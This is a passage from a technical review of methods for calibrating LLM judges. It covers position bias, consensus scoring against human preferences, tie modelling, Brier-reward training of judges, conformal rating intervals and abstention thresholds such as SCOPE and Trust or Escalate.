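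A single b_k per judge also assumes that the bias is the same for every pair. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) provides evidence against this. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, played students choosing between two tutors' answers. On average it favoured the first answer by 0.24 to 0.48 in log-odds, depending on the group of students. If this bias were constant, the log-odds from the two answer orders would be almost perfectly correlated, but their correlation was only 0.65 to 0.72. Random variation between runs explains little of this, because repeated runs gave nearly the same results. Subtracting b_k would remove this judge's average bias but not the part that varies from pair to pair.

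### Aligning the judges with people

Judges without position bias can still disagree with people, so DIAL has a second step that uses human choices. It combines the judges' scores into a consensus score μ for each chatbot. In the simplest version, the human scores are a multiple of the consensus:

P(people prefer i to j) = σ(c(μ_i − μ_j)).

This is temperature scaling of the consensus, with T = 1/c.

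With 20 chatbots, the human choices now have to determine only one parameter, c, instead of 19 score differences. As in the comparison of CORDIAL with Dirichlet calibration, each parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss with n labels. Using the consensus therefore gives a lower expected log loss unless it raises the lowest achievable log loss by more than about 18/(2n). That limit is 0.045 with 200 human choices but only 0.003 with 3,200, so a slightly wrong consensus reduces the expected log loss when there are few human choices and increases it when there are many.

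Cai and colleagues handle this with a version that adjusts the consensus itself by minimizing the log loss on human choices plus λ times the log loss on the judges' choices. A very large λ keeps the judges' consensus, while λ = 0 ignores the judges. They choose λ by estimating how well each fit would predict a human choice left out of the fitting.

The DIAL experiments used more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks, with every pair judged in both orders. One test used five order-sensitive judges and swapped the display order in only 5% of the comparisons. A fit that ignored order then predicted held-out human choices much worse. Adding eight artificial judges that responded only to position worsened its predictions further, while DIAL stayed stable.

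DIAL also needed few human labels to rank the 20 chatbots on Chatbot Arena. It agreed well with the held-out human ranking with fewer than 800 human choices. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to human choices alone needed at least 800 to give finite scores in every test, because a chatbot that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score. But a method simpler than DIAL, which ranks the chatbots from human choices and then uses the judges' consensus to set the scores, came within 0.013 of DIAL in rank correlation wherever it could run, and was slightly better at 3,200 choices.

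DIAL predicts how often people prefer one chatbot to another, which is enough for a leaderboard. It can't predict which of two particular answers people will prefer, because it gives every answer from the same chatbot the same score.

### When preferences form a cycle

In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges' preferences contradict each other. Eight open models with at most 9 billion parameters compared all 16 summaries of each news article in SummEval, all six replies to each dialogue in Topical-Chat, and passages retrieved for search questions. The *cycle rate* is the number of loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, divided by the number of groups of three texts. A judge that picks winners by tossing a coin has a cycle rate of 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are loops.

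In comparisons of how engaging Topical-Chat replies were, the average cycle rate was 0.44. Cycles alone can't produce a rate above 0.40, because if every pair of six replies has one winner, at most 8 of the 20 groups of three can form a cycle. The researchers probably counted verdicts before averaging the two presentation orders, so A could beat B in one order and lose in the other. If so, their cycle rates include position bias.

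Contradictions matter when a researcher turns the comparisons into a ranking. The researcher can fit the Bradley–Terry model to the judge's probabilities, which Qian and colleagues call a soft fit, or only to the winner of each pair, which they call a hard fit. In their experiments the judge compared every pair of texts, so the soft fit ranks texts by their total probability of winning and the hard fit ranks them by their number of wins. This is because the best fit makes each text's predicted probabilities of winning add up to its observed total, and a text with a higher score has a higher predicted total.

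If the probabilities come from a Bradley–Terry model, both fits give the same ranking. But suppose a judge compares four summaries as follows.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | Wins | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3 | 1.80 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2 | 2.30 |

The hard fit puts A first and the soft fit puts B first. The probabilities are inconsistent even though the preferences contain no cycle. If A beats B with probability 0.60 and B beats C with probability 0.95, A should beat C with probability of about 0.97. Which ranking is better depends on whether the sizes of the judge's probabilities are informative or mostly noise.

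The table gives the average rank correlation with human ratings for four of the judges and for all eight combined.

| Judge | Summaries, hard | Summaries, soft | Dialogue, hard | Dialogue, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| All eight | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

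Hard votes did better for six of the eight judges on each of these two datasets, though often by very little. On the retrieved passages, they did better for only three. Judges with higher cycle rates generally gained more from hard votes, but Mistral was an exception when it judged the coherence of summaries. When the researchers combined all the judges, soft probabilities did better, presumably because averaging cancels much of the noise in individual judges' probabilities.

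Qian and colleagues also found that soft fits beat a ranking by average win probability, and they credit the global structure of the Bradley–Terry model. That can't be the reason, since both methods give the same ranking when they use the same complete set of probabilities. A more likely explanation is that they averaged over the two answer orders before the Bradley–Terry fits but not for the simple average.

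The paper's method, BT-σ, gives each judge a temperature T_k, so that judge k's probability of preferring text i to text j is σ((s_i − s_j) / T_k). It estimates the temperatures and the texts' scores s together, without human labels. A judge whose probabilities fit the panel's shared ranking poorly gets a high temperature and has less influence. The average rank correlation rose from 0.494 to 0.505 on summaries and from 0.585 to 0.599 on dialogue. Fitting each judge's temperature to human labels instead gave about 0.502 and 0.584, even though the researchers fitted them on the test data.

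BT-σ, which Qian and colleagues describe as unsupervised calibration, calibrates the judges only relative to each other. It uses no human choices, so it can't determine whether a probability of 0.8 matches the preferences of 80% of people. The researchers acknowledge that if most judges consistently favour long answers, the combined ranking will too.

### Tie rates depend on the prompt

Dadkhahi and colleagues gave LLM judges 336 pairs of Chinese–English translations that human raters had considered equally good. With three versions of the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared ties in 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of its comparisons. The first version asked for a tie if both translations had "the same accuracy and fluency", and the third if they were "indistinguishable in quality". DeepSeek-V3.1's tie rate varied less, from 28.9% to 32.6%.

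Forbidding ties would avoid this problem but can increase position bias. On the same pairs in both orders, Gemini chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times when it had to pick a winner, a difference of 14.6% of those choices. When it could declare a tie, the counts were 220 and 199, a difference of 5.0%. (The study's published 3.1% divides by all verdicts, including the ties.)

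Taking the majority of several runs doesn't correct a tie rate that is too high or too low, and it treats a 5–4 vote like a 9–0 vote. Dadkhahi and colleagues therefore run the judge n times, with A shown first in half the runs, and use the full vote count to predict whether people will prefer A, prefer B or call a tie.

Let c_A, c_B and c_0 be the numbers of votes for A, for B and for a tie. The model uses two values computed from them:

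s = ½ ln((c_A + 1) / (c_B + 1)),

t = ln((c_0 + 1) / (n + 1)).

The first value measures the margin of the vote. It is half the natural log of the ratio of the two vote counts, with 1 added to each count to keep the value finite when one side gets no votes. A 5–4 vote gives ½ ln(6/5) = 0.09, and a 9–0 vote gives ½ ln(10/1) = 1.15. The second value rises with the share of ties.

The statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1970, and the method follows his approach. It gives each outcome a positive weight:

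- A wins: e^u, with u = βs
- B wins: e^(−u)
- tie: e^η, with η = η₀ + γt.

Each probability is the corresponding weight divided by the sum of all three. The parameter β controls how much the margin counts. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds of A over B are 2u = β ln((c_A + 1) / (c_B + 1)), so β works like an inverse temperature on the vote counts. The parameter η₀ sets how common ties are overall, and γ sets how strongly the judge's own tie votes count. Swapping the answers changes the sign of s, which exchanges the probabilities for A and B and leaves the probability of a tie the same.

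With β = 1 and a tie weight of 1, for example, the two votes give these probabilities:

| Vote | A wins | Tie | B wins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 | tie |
| 9–0 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 | A |

The decision rule minimizes the expected absolute error, counting a win and a tie as one step apart and a win and a loss as two. Choosing A has an expected error of P(tie) + 2P(B), and choosing a tie has an expected error of P(A) + P(B). Choosing A is therefore better exactly when P(A) > P(B) + P(tie), or equivalently when P(A) > ½. The same holds for B, so the rule selects a tie unless one answer's probability of winning is above ½. In the 5–4 example, it selects a tie even though a win for A is more likely, because a tie can be wrong by at most one step.

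Absolute error is awkward to minimize directly, because small changes to the parameters usually leave every decision unchanged. Dadkhahi and colleagues therefore fit the three parameters with the ranked probability score, which changes smoothly as the parameters change. For the 9–0 vote in the example, the score is 0.09 if people prefer A, 0.50 if they call a tie and 1.36 if they prefer B.

### Fewer errors, but also fewer winners

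The researchers fitted the model on a random 5% of the pairs for each task, about 25 to 90 pairs, and tested it on the rest. Two tasks used translations. The other six came from RewardBench 2, where a "tie" is a pair of answers that were both accepted or both rejected. The table shows the average absolute error of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 12 votes per pair. For comparison, it also shows the error from always declaring a tie, which equals the share of pairs with a winner.

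| Task | Always a tie | Majority vote | Tie model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Chinese–English translation | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Factuality | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Precise instructions | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Safety | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The tie model had the lowest error on all eight tasks, including the two not shown. It also had the lowest error on RewardBench 2 with two other LLMs as judges. Going from 4 votes to 12 reduced its error on every task, while the error of majority voting often stayed the same or increased.

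On factuality, however, it was only slightly better than always declaring a tie. Majority voting was much worse than that, because it called about 6% of the pairs ties when 53% were. The detailed results show where the improvement came from:

| Factuality pairs | Majority vote correct | Tie model correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is better | 81% | 34% |
| Tie | 8% | 75% |

The tie model correctly identified far more ties but missed about two thirds of the winners, usually by predicting a tie. This reduces absolute error but makes the model worse for a system that has to pick the better answer. The labels also treat two rejected answers as a tie even if one is better, so they mark a judge wrong for correctly preferring it.

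The Chinese–English results are more convincing. Majority voting produced ties in 49% of cases, compared with 18% for people. The tie model reduced the 49% to 33% and correctly identified 60% of the winners, up from 49%. With an alternative prompt that produced too few ties, it reduced the error by about 0.04, as much as with the original prompt. The same three-parameter model can therefore correct for either too many or too few ties, if it is refitted for each prompt.

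The parameters often don't transfer between tasks. Parameters fitted on Chinese–English translation raised the error on the RewardBench 2 tasks by 0.14 to 0.20, more than the model's advantage over majority voting. Parameters fitted on mathematics worked almost equally well on safety, where, as in mathematics, about half of the pairs are ties. But parameters fitted on factuality, which has a similar share of ties, transferred poorly to the other tasks. Transfer depends on both the judge's tendency to declare ties and the number of ties in the labels.

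Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the corrected judge with eight human raters of Chinese–English translations. They left out one rater at a time and used the majority of the others as the reference. With 12 votes, the judge agreed with the reference more often than seven of the eight raters did. But only the judge was corrected for declaring too many or too few ties. A rater who is stricter about ties than the others would agree with the reference less often, even though the same model could correct for this.

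All these results concern decisions. The study doesn't report how well the three probabilities are calibrated on new pairs, so it doesn't show whether people call a tie in about 22% of the cases where the model gives a tie a probability of 0.22.

### Training a judge to predict how people split

When people disagree about a pair, the target is the preference share. Li and colleagues trained two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, as judges that state this share directly, using two kinds of training with the same number of labels.

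In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to write a given text. The researchers used 5,000 pairs with ten choices each. If seven of the ten choices favoured B, the target text contained a probability of 0.7 for B. The share is an accurate target, but the training loss depends only on how likely the model is to write exactly that text, so preferring 0.6 to 0.1 does not lower the loss when the target is 0.7.

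In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own probability p and receives a reward. Here the researchers used 50,000 pairs with one choice each. With y = 1 if the recorded choice was B and 0 otherwise, the Brier reward is

1 − (p − y)²,

and a reply without a readable probability gets 0. This is 1 minus the Brier penalty, so the expected reward is highest when p equals q, the share of people who prefer B. If the model's probability varies between attempts, the expected reward falls by the variance of p. For example, if 70% of people prefer B, always stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average. Switching between 0.5 and 0.9 earns 0.75, and always stating 1.0 earns 0.70. Since the expected reward for stating q, 1 − q(1 − q), is never below 0.75, leaving out the number never pays.

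The log reward is ln p if the choice was B and ln(1 − p) if it was A, with p kept between 0.001 and 0.999. Its expected value, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is highest where its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero, which is at p = q. Within those limits, the best answer is therefore the same as under the Brier reward. But a confident judge can lose up to 6.9 points when one person has a minority opinion, compared with at most 1 under the Brier reward. Li and colleagues suggest that such large penalties made training less stable, which would explain why the log reward gave worse results.

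A proper reward recovers the share only if the training algorithm preserves the sizes of the rewards. The researchers used an algorithm called GRPO, which generates several replies to the same prompt, here 32, and reinforces those with above-average rewards. All 32 replies face the same recorded choice, so if it was B, the reply with the highest probability for B does best. Suppose the model already states the correct share of 0.7. A choice of B then pulls the probability up with a strength proportional to 0.3, and a choice of A pulls it down with a strength proportional to 0.7. Because B choices are more common, the two pulls balance:

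0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7.

Standard GRPO, however, divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. This makes both pulls about equally strong, so the more common choice prevails and the probability drifts above 0.7. Li and colleagues don't say whether they kept this step.

### How much of the gain needs training?

The judges were tested on 1,000 pairs with ten choices each. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B. Squared error is calculated against the observed preference share, while ECE uses the majority choice as the label and leaves out ties.

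| Method | Squared error | ECE | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.1255 | 0.1183 | 78% |
| Token probability | 0.1162 | 0.1285 | 81% |
| Token probability with temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.0827 | 81% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0972 | 0.0972 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.0934 | 0.1141 | 85% |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0879 | 87% |

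Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward had the lowest squared error, but temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE. The higher ECE isn't a failure of the training. Baan and colleagues showed that a judge that gives correct preference shares has a positive ECE against majority labels whenever people disagree. Squared error is the better measure here because it uses the shares themselves.

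Even so, temperature scaling alone reduced the squared error of the raw token probabilities by about four fifths as much as the best trained judge did. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the error by about two thirds as much. The remaining improvement came with better verdicts, which temperature scaling can't provide. Gemma's agreement with the majority rose from 81% to 87%, and Qwen's from 74% to 86%.

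Training also reduced position bias. Gemma's verbalized verdicts stayed the same in both orders for 73% of pairs before training and 89% after. For Qwen, the share rose from 50% to 90%. The training data contained every pair in both orders with the label flipped, which probably helped. Temperature scaling moved the probabilities towards 0.5, which reduced the difference between the two orders, but about as many verdicts still depended on order.

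Reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one choice each also beat supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten choices each, but these methods differ in both the training algorithm and the data. In a further test with Qwen, reinforcement learning did worse on the 5,000 pairs with ten choices each than on the 50,000 pairs with one. For a fixed number of labels, it therefore seems better to collect one choice on each of many pairs for training.

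### Did the simulated population resemble people?

Li and colleagues took all of the training choices from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than from people. They had it choose the better answer while playing one of seven personas. An "everyday user" had four times the weight of each of the other six, who included a technical specialist, a safety advocate and someone who prefers short answers. The preference shares therefore describe how often Gemini chose B under this mix of personas, and a judge could predict them perfectly but still be wrong about how often people would choose B.

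The researchers also tested the trained judges on PandaLM, a set of 1,000 pairs with three human labels each. After training with the Brier reward, Gemma agreed with the majority label on 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But their F1 scores, which weight wins for A, wins for B and ties equally, were almost the same, at 0.622 for Gemma and 0.618 for GPT-4. Neither measure shows whether the stated probabilities match the share of people who prefer each response.

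Puech and colleagues compared a simulated judge's probabilities with human choices. For each student profile and pair of tutors' answers, the judge, gpt-6-luna, made 16 choices, covering both orders and both ways of assigning the labels A and B. The researchers converted these choices into a probability, using a formula that limits it to between 0.1 and 0.9. Two of the authors then read 204 of the same comparisons and chose the answer they thought the student would prefer, without seeing the judge's choices.

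| Judge's probability for its favourite | Comparisons | Average probability | Authors chose the favourite | Authors agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to below 0.7 | 38 | 0.59 | 62% | 55% |
| 0.7 to below 0.9 | 78 | 0.80 | 66% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 88 | 0.90 | 85% | 82% |

The judge was overconfident in the middle group, where its average confidence of 0.80 was above the 95% interval of 59% to 74% for the authors' choices. The average gap over all comparisons was 8 percentage points. The judge's confidence also reflected how much the two authors disagreed. If two people each independently choose the favourite with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.9 this is 82%, which equals the observed agreement rate.

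Overall, the judge agreed with the two authors in 74% and 73% of comparisons, and the authors agreed with each other in 70%. This suggests that a simulated judge can predict such choices about as well as another reader of the same profile. But the authors were also guessing what a fictional student would prefer, and one of them had written the profiles. Two human choices per comparison are also too few to test the judge's probability for a particular pair.

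## Tests of statistical guarantees: rating intervals and abstention

A calibration map estimates how likely an answer is to be correct or preferred, but it does not guarantee that the estimate holds for new answers. *Conformal prediction* uses a calibration set to choose a threshold that guarantees a stated error rate, on average, for new cases. This guarantee holds even if the judge is badly calibrated, but a poor judge produces very wide rating intervals or abstains from most comparisons.

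### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a judge and a human grader have both rated 19 answers, and the distances between their ratings are sorted from smallest to largest. If a new answer is exchangeable with the old ones, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the old distances. Ties can only raise this chance. An interval that extends by that 18th distance on both sides of the judge's rating contains the human rating with the same probability.

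In general, with n labelled answers and an accepted error rate α, the threshold q̂ is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest distance, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a judge's rating ŷ, the interval is

[ŷ − q̂, ŷ + q̂].

*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the human rating. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new answers. With a 90% target, the true coverage varies between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 100 answers and about 1 point for sets of 1,000.

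Calibration has to hold at every stated probability, but 90% coverage is an average over all cases, so coverage could be 99% for easy answers and 60% for hard ones.

The answer format determines which guarantee is useful. A rating interval can widen until it covers enough human ratings. A forced choice can only widen to include both A and B, which always covers the right answer but doesn't pick a winner. If a judge returns both for half of the pairs and picks the wrong winner in 20% of the rest, its coverage is 90%, which overstates how often its picks are right. For pairs and correct-or-incorrect verdicts, it is more useful to limit the error rate among the verdicts that a system accepts and have the judge abstain on the rest.

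### A valid interval can be nearly useless

Suppose 99 answers have both human and judge ratings from 1 to 5. The two ratings are equal for 40 answers, one point apart for 35, two points apart for 20 and three points apart for 4. With a 10% error rate, the threshold is the 90th smallest distance, which is 2. When the judge gives a 4, the interval is 2 to 5, because the scale ends at 5. This interval is valid but rules out only a rating of 1. If people give a 1 to only 5% of answers, the interval 2 to 5 would cover 95% of human ratings without any judge.

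Real intervals can be almost as uninformative. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested judges that rate answers to questions about images from 1 to 5. With the method they recommend, the intervals of one judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, covered 90.0% of human ratings and had an average width of 3.05. Width is the upper end minus the lower end, so the whole scale has a width of 4. Only 11% of the human ratings in this dataset were 1s, so returning "2 to 5" for every answer would have covered 89% of them with a width of 3.

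Gemini 2.5 Flash had the narrowest intervals of the three judges, with a width of 2.85 and almost the same coverage. It gave a single rating a probability above 0.99 in 83% of cases, but its rating matched the human one only 32% of the time. Conformal prediction doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because it uses the calibration set to measure how far human ratings typically are from what the judge's output suggests.

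### Nine ways to build an interval

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared nine conformal methods on ratings of summaries and written reasoning. Each method predicted an interval for the human rating from the log-probabilities of the tokens `1` to `5` at the position where the judge gave its rating, with a target coverage of 90%. They tested the methods on 30 random splits of each dataset, using half the data for calibration and half for testing.

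Seven methods treat the rating as a number. *Conformalized quantile regression* (CQR), for example, predicts the 5th and 95th percentiles of the human rating, then uses the calibration set to widen or narrow that interval by the same amount at each end. R2CCP uses a neural network to estimate how likely each point on the scale is, and keeps the points whose estimated likelihood is above a threshold. The other two treat the ratings as ordered categories. One of them, Ordinal APS, starts with the judge's most probable rating and adds neighbouring ratings until their total probability reaches a threshold.

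The table gives average width and coverage for one judge, Qwen2.5-72B.

| Rated texts | CQR | R2CCP | Ordinal APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, consistency | 0.98 / 94% | 0.59 / 92% | 2.86 / 90% |
| Summaries, coherence | 2.72 / 94% | 2.43 / 93% | 3.01 / 91% |
| Summaries, fluency | 1.45 / 95% | 0.95 / 92% | 3.05 / 45% |
| Reasoning about a text (DROP) | 3.79 / 97% | 2.34 / 90% | 0.25 / 57% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.34 / 95% | 1.96 / 89% | 0.46 / 71% |

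These figures include a correction that Sheng and colleagues call boundary adjustment, which rounds the ends of each interval to possible ratings. If only whole ratings are possible, an interval of 2.2–3.9 contains only 3, but rounding widens it to 2–4, which contains 2, 3 and 4. Rounding can also shorten an interval, such as from 1.8–4.2 to 2–4, but it never removes a possible rating. Coverage can therefore rise even when the average width stays the same. With one method on a set of explanations, coverage rose from 86% to 96% at an average width of 1.91.

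Coverage was well below the target in several results. Before rounding, a histogram-based method covered only 69% of the ratings on DROP with GPT-4o mini as the judge, 21 points below the target. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning datasets, with about 200 examples each, were too small for good calibration. That can't explain such a large shortfall, because a small calibration set makes coverage vary more between splits without lowering its average. The cause could be reusing labels. If a method fits its model and sets its threshold on the same answers, its errors on those answers are smaller than on new ones, so the threshold is too small.

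Ordinal APS did worst on GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings, which differed from the human ratings by about two points on average. It covered only 14% of the human ratings. If a judge puts almost all its probability on a 3 when people give a 5, a valid version of the method has to return almost the whole scale. The valid version did this when Kumar and colleagues used it, returning intervals that had an average width of 3.99 and covered 99.9% of human ratings.

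The midpoint of an interval can also replace the judge's score. For GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings, this cut the mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. The midpoints' rank correlation with human ratings was 0.33, hardly better than the 0.32 for the probability-weighted mean rating, so the error fell mostly because the midpoints corrected the judge's tendency to rate too low.

### Why wide intervals need not mean a confused judge

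Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used part of the same summary dataset and concluded that their judges can't grade fluency reliably, which is nearly the opposite of the previous conclusion. They used the simple method from the first example, with one distance for all of a judge's ratings on a given quality. All 16 combinations of four judges and four qualities met the 90% target, but the fluency sets contained an average of 4.8 to 5.0 of the five possible ratings.

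If a harsh judge mostly gives 3s where people mostly give 5s, an interval centred on the judge's score must extend two points in both directions to reach the human ratings. The methods in the table first estimate that a 3 from this judge usually corresponds to a human 5, so their intervals can be narrower. Narrow intervals don't prove that the judge is good, though, because most expert fluency ratings in this dataset are 5s, and a fixed interval near the top of the scale would cover most of them.

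Gupta and Kumar suggest sending an answer to a person when its set of ratings covers the whole scale. But in their method, the size of the set depends only on how close the judge's score is to an end of the scale. If the set includes every rating within 2 of the score, a score of 3 always gives five ratings and a score of 5 always gives three. The rule would then send every answer with a middling score to a person. Across all judges and qualities, set size had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the judge's error, but within a single quality the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34. Much of the overall correlation therefore reflects differences between the qualities.

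### Coverage for groups and panels

High average coverage can hide poor coverage of the ratings that matter most. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the intervals after rounding covered 98% of all human ratings but only 88.9% of ratings of 1, because judges rate very bad answers too highly. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that exact coverage for every individual input is impossible with finite data without strong assumptions.

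Using a separate threshold for each group can provide coverage within a few known groups. When Kumar and colleagues did this for easy, medium and hard tasks, the average interval width on easy tasks fell from 3.55 to 2.96, and coverage on hard tasks rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. This method can't correct the low coverage for very bad answers, because choosing their threshold would require knowing the human rating of a new answer.

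Better labels and an easier task narrowed the intervals far more. On image captions rated by several people, LLaVA-Critic's intervals had an average width of 0.68, with the same 90% coverage. The captions differ from the other dataset in both task and number of raters, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of several judges. It takes a weighted average of their lower ends and another of their upper ends, then uses a separate calibration set to widen or narrow the resulting interval. This last step guarantees the target coverage by the same argument as for a single judge.

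The published results don't fit that guarantee. On one reasoning dataset, for instance, the histogram-based method covered 73%, 77% and 73% of the ratings with three single judges. It covered 74% with all three combined, although the final step should have raised coverage to 90%. Most of the combined widths and coverages are close to the average for the single judges. The single-judge figures are identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, even though Liu describes a smaller calibration set. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for combining judges. In a different test by Kumar and colleagues, intervals predicted from three judges' probabilities together were wider than those predicted from Gemini's alone (3.14 against 2.85).

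### Accepting only stable preferences

For pairwise judging, Badshah and colleagues limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. Their method, SCOPE, starts from the judge's probability for answer A, averaged over both answer orders. Suppose this probability is 0.95 when A comes first and 0.15 when it comes second. The judge is confident both times, but it picks whichever answer comes first. The average p̄ is 0.55, and its entropy is

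−0.55 ln 0.55 − 0.45 ln 0.45 = 0.688,

close to the maximum of ln 2 = 0.693. If the judge had given A a probability of 0.95 in both orders, the entropy would be 0.199. SCOPE accepts a verdict if its entropy is below a threshold. Since entropy depends only on how far p̄ is from 0.5, a threshold on p̄ itself would accept the same verdicts. The benefit comes from averaging over the two orders.

To set the threshold, SCOPE counts the accepted calibration pairs, m, and the wrong verdicts among them, e. Each wrong verdict adds 1 − α to a sum and each right one subtracts α. The sum must be at most −1:

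e(1 − α) − (m − e)α ≤ −1, which simplifies to m ≥ (e + 1) / α.

With a 10% error target, SCOPE therefore needs at least 30 accepted pairs if two verdicts are wrong, and at least 10 if none are. The 1 added to the error count allows for the next verdict being wrong. SCOPE chooses the highest threshold that meets the condition.

This condition depends only on whether each verdict was right, so it could also apply to correctness verdicts. It could apply to ratings too if an error meant, say, being more than one point from the human rating. Only the averaging over answer orders is specific to pairs.

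### A gap in the proof

As the threshold rises, the condition can be met, then broken, then met again. For example, ten correct verdicts satisfy it, an error on the 11th breaks it, and nine more correct verdicts restore it. According to *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the standard guarantee for choosing such thresholds "can fail arbitrarily badly" in this situation.

The proof by Badshah and colleagues doesn't avoid the problem, because it treats the new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs even after the threshold has been chosen, when only the calibration pairs determined that threshold. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and its entropy is unrelated to its errors. In about 11% of calibration sets (0.8¹⁰), the ten pairs with the lowest entropy contain no errors, so SCOPE finds an acceptable threshold. Among the new verdicts it then accepts,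 20% are wrong, twice the target. Even if SCOPE abstains completely with other calibration sets, the error rate among accepted verdicts is still 20%.

The problem should be small when the judge is informative and there are many labels. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that, for bounded losses and a threshold chosen from m candidates, the expected loss exceeds its target by an amount on the order of √(log(m) / n), where n is the number of calibration cases.

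### How many verdicts SCOPE accepts

Badshah and colleagues tested four open judges on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, using half for calibration. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%. The table shows the results on MT-Bench. The simple threshold is set where the observed error rate in the calibration set meets the target, without a correction for chance.

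| Judge | Error if all accepted | Simple threshold: accepted / wrong | SCOPE: accepted / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 10.2% / 11.6% | 24.6% / 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 56.6% / 12.4% | 50.4% / 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 42.6% / 10.3% | 50.2% / 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 39.6% / 10.2% | 54.3% / 9.8% |

For the smallest judge, SCOPE accepted 2.4 times as many verdicts as the simple threshold. Better information about which verdicts are reliable must explain the gain, because SCOPE's acceptance condition is the stricter of the two. SCOPE averaged token probabilities over both answer orders, while the simple threshold used those from a single order.

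The averaged probabilities were still not well calibrated. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, their ECE was 0.174. SCOPE needs them only to rank reliable verdicts above unreliable ones, which they did fairly well (AUROC 0.777).

On the hard pairs of JudgeBench, SCOPE accepted only 2% of verdicts from the 7B judge and 11% from the 14B judge. The average error rates were about 5% and 6%, but these averages probably count a split with no accepted verdicts as having no errors. They are a poor test of the guarantee when a judge abstains on almost every pair.

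### A guarantee for most calibration sets

An error rate that averages 9.8% across calibration sets can still exceed 10% for many of them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set yields a threshold at which accepted verdicts agree with the human majority at least 1 − α of the time.

Their method computes an upper confidence limit for the error rate at each threshold. It starts with the strictest threshold, relaxes it step by step and stops before the limit exceeds α. With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted pairs to pass if the judge made no errors on them (because 0.9²² is just below 0.1), and at least 52 if it made two. SCOPE requires 10 and 30 pairs in the same two cases.

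Jung and colleagues also use several judges to save money. A cheap model judges each pair first, and a stronger model sees the pair only if the cheaper one isn't confident enough. With Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in sequence, the results over 1,000 random splits were as follows:

| Data | Target agreement | Verdicts accepted | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
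| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

On the summaries, a GPT-4 threshold chosen from the observed error rate alone accepted about as many verdicts (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

The confidence values come from *simulated annotators*. The method prompts the judge five times on each pair, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averages the five probabilities. On the summaries, this lowered GPT-4's ECE from 0.196 to 0.039. Examples with random preferences lowered it to 0.079, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on imitating real people.

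Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepted 25% to 54% of verdicts on MT-Bench, compared with 17% to 23% for *Trust or Escalate*. But *Trust or Escalate* provides a stronger guarantee. Badshah and colleagues also ran it with a single judge and replaced the averaged probabilities with a vote count that has only three possible values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

### When the guarantees fail

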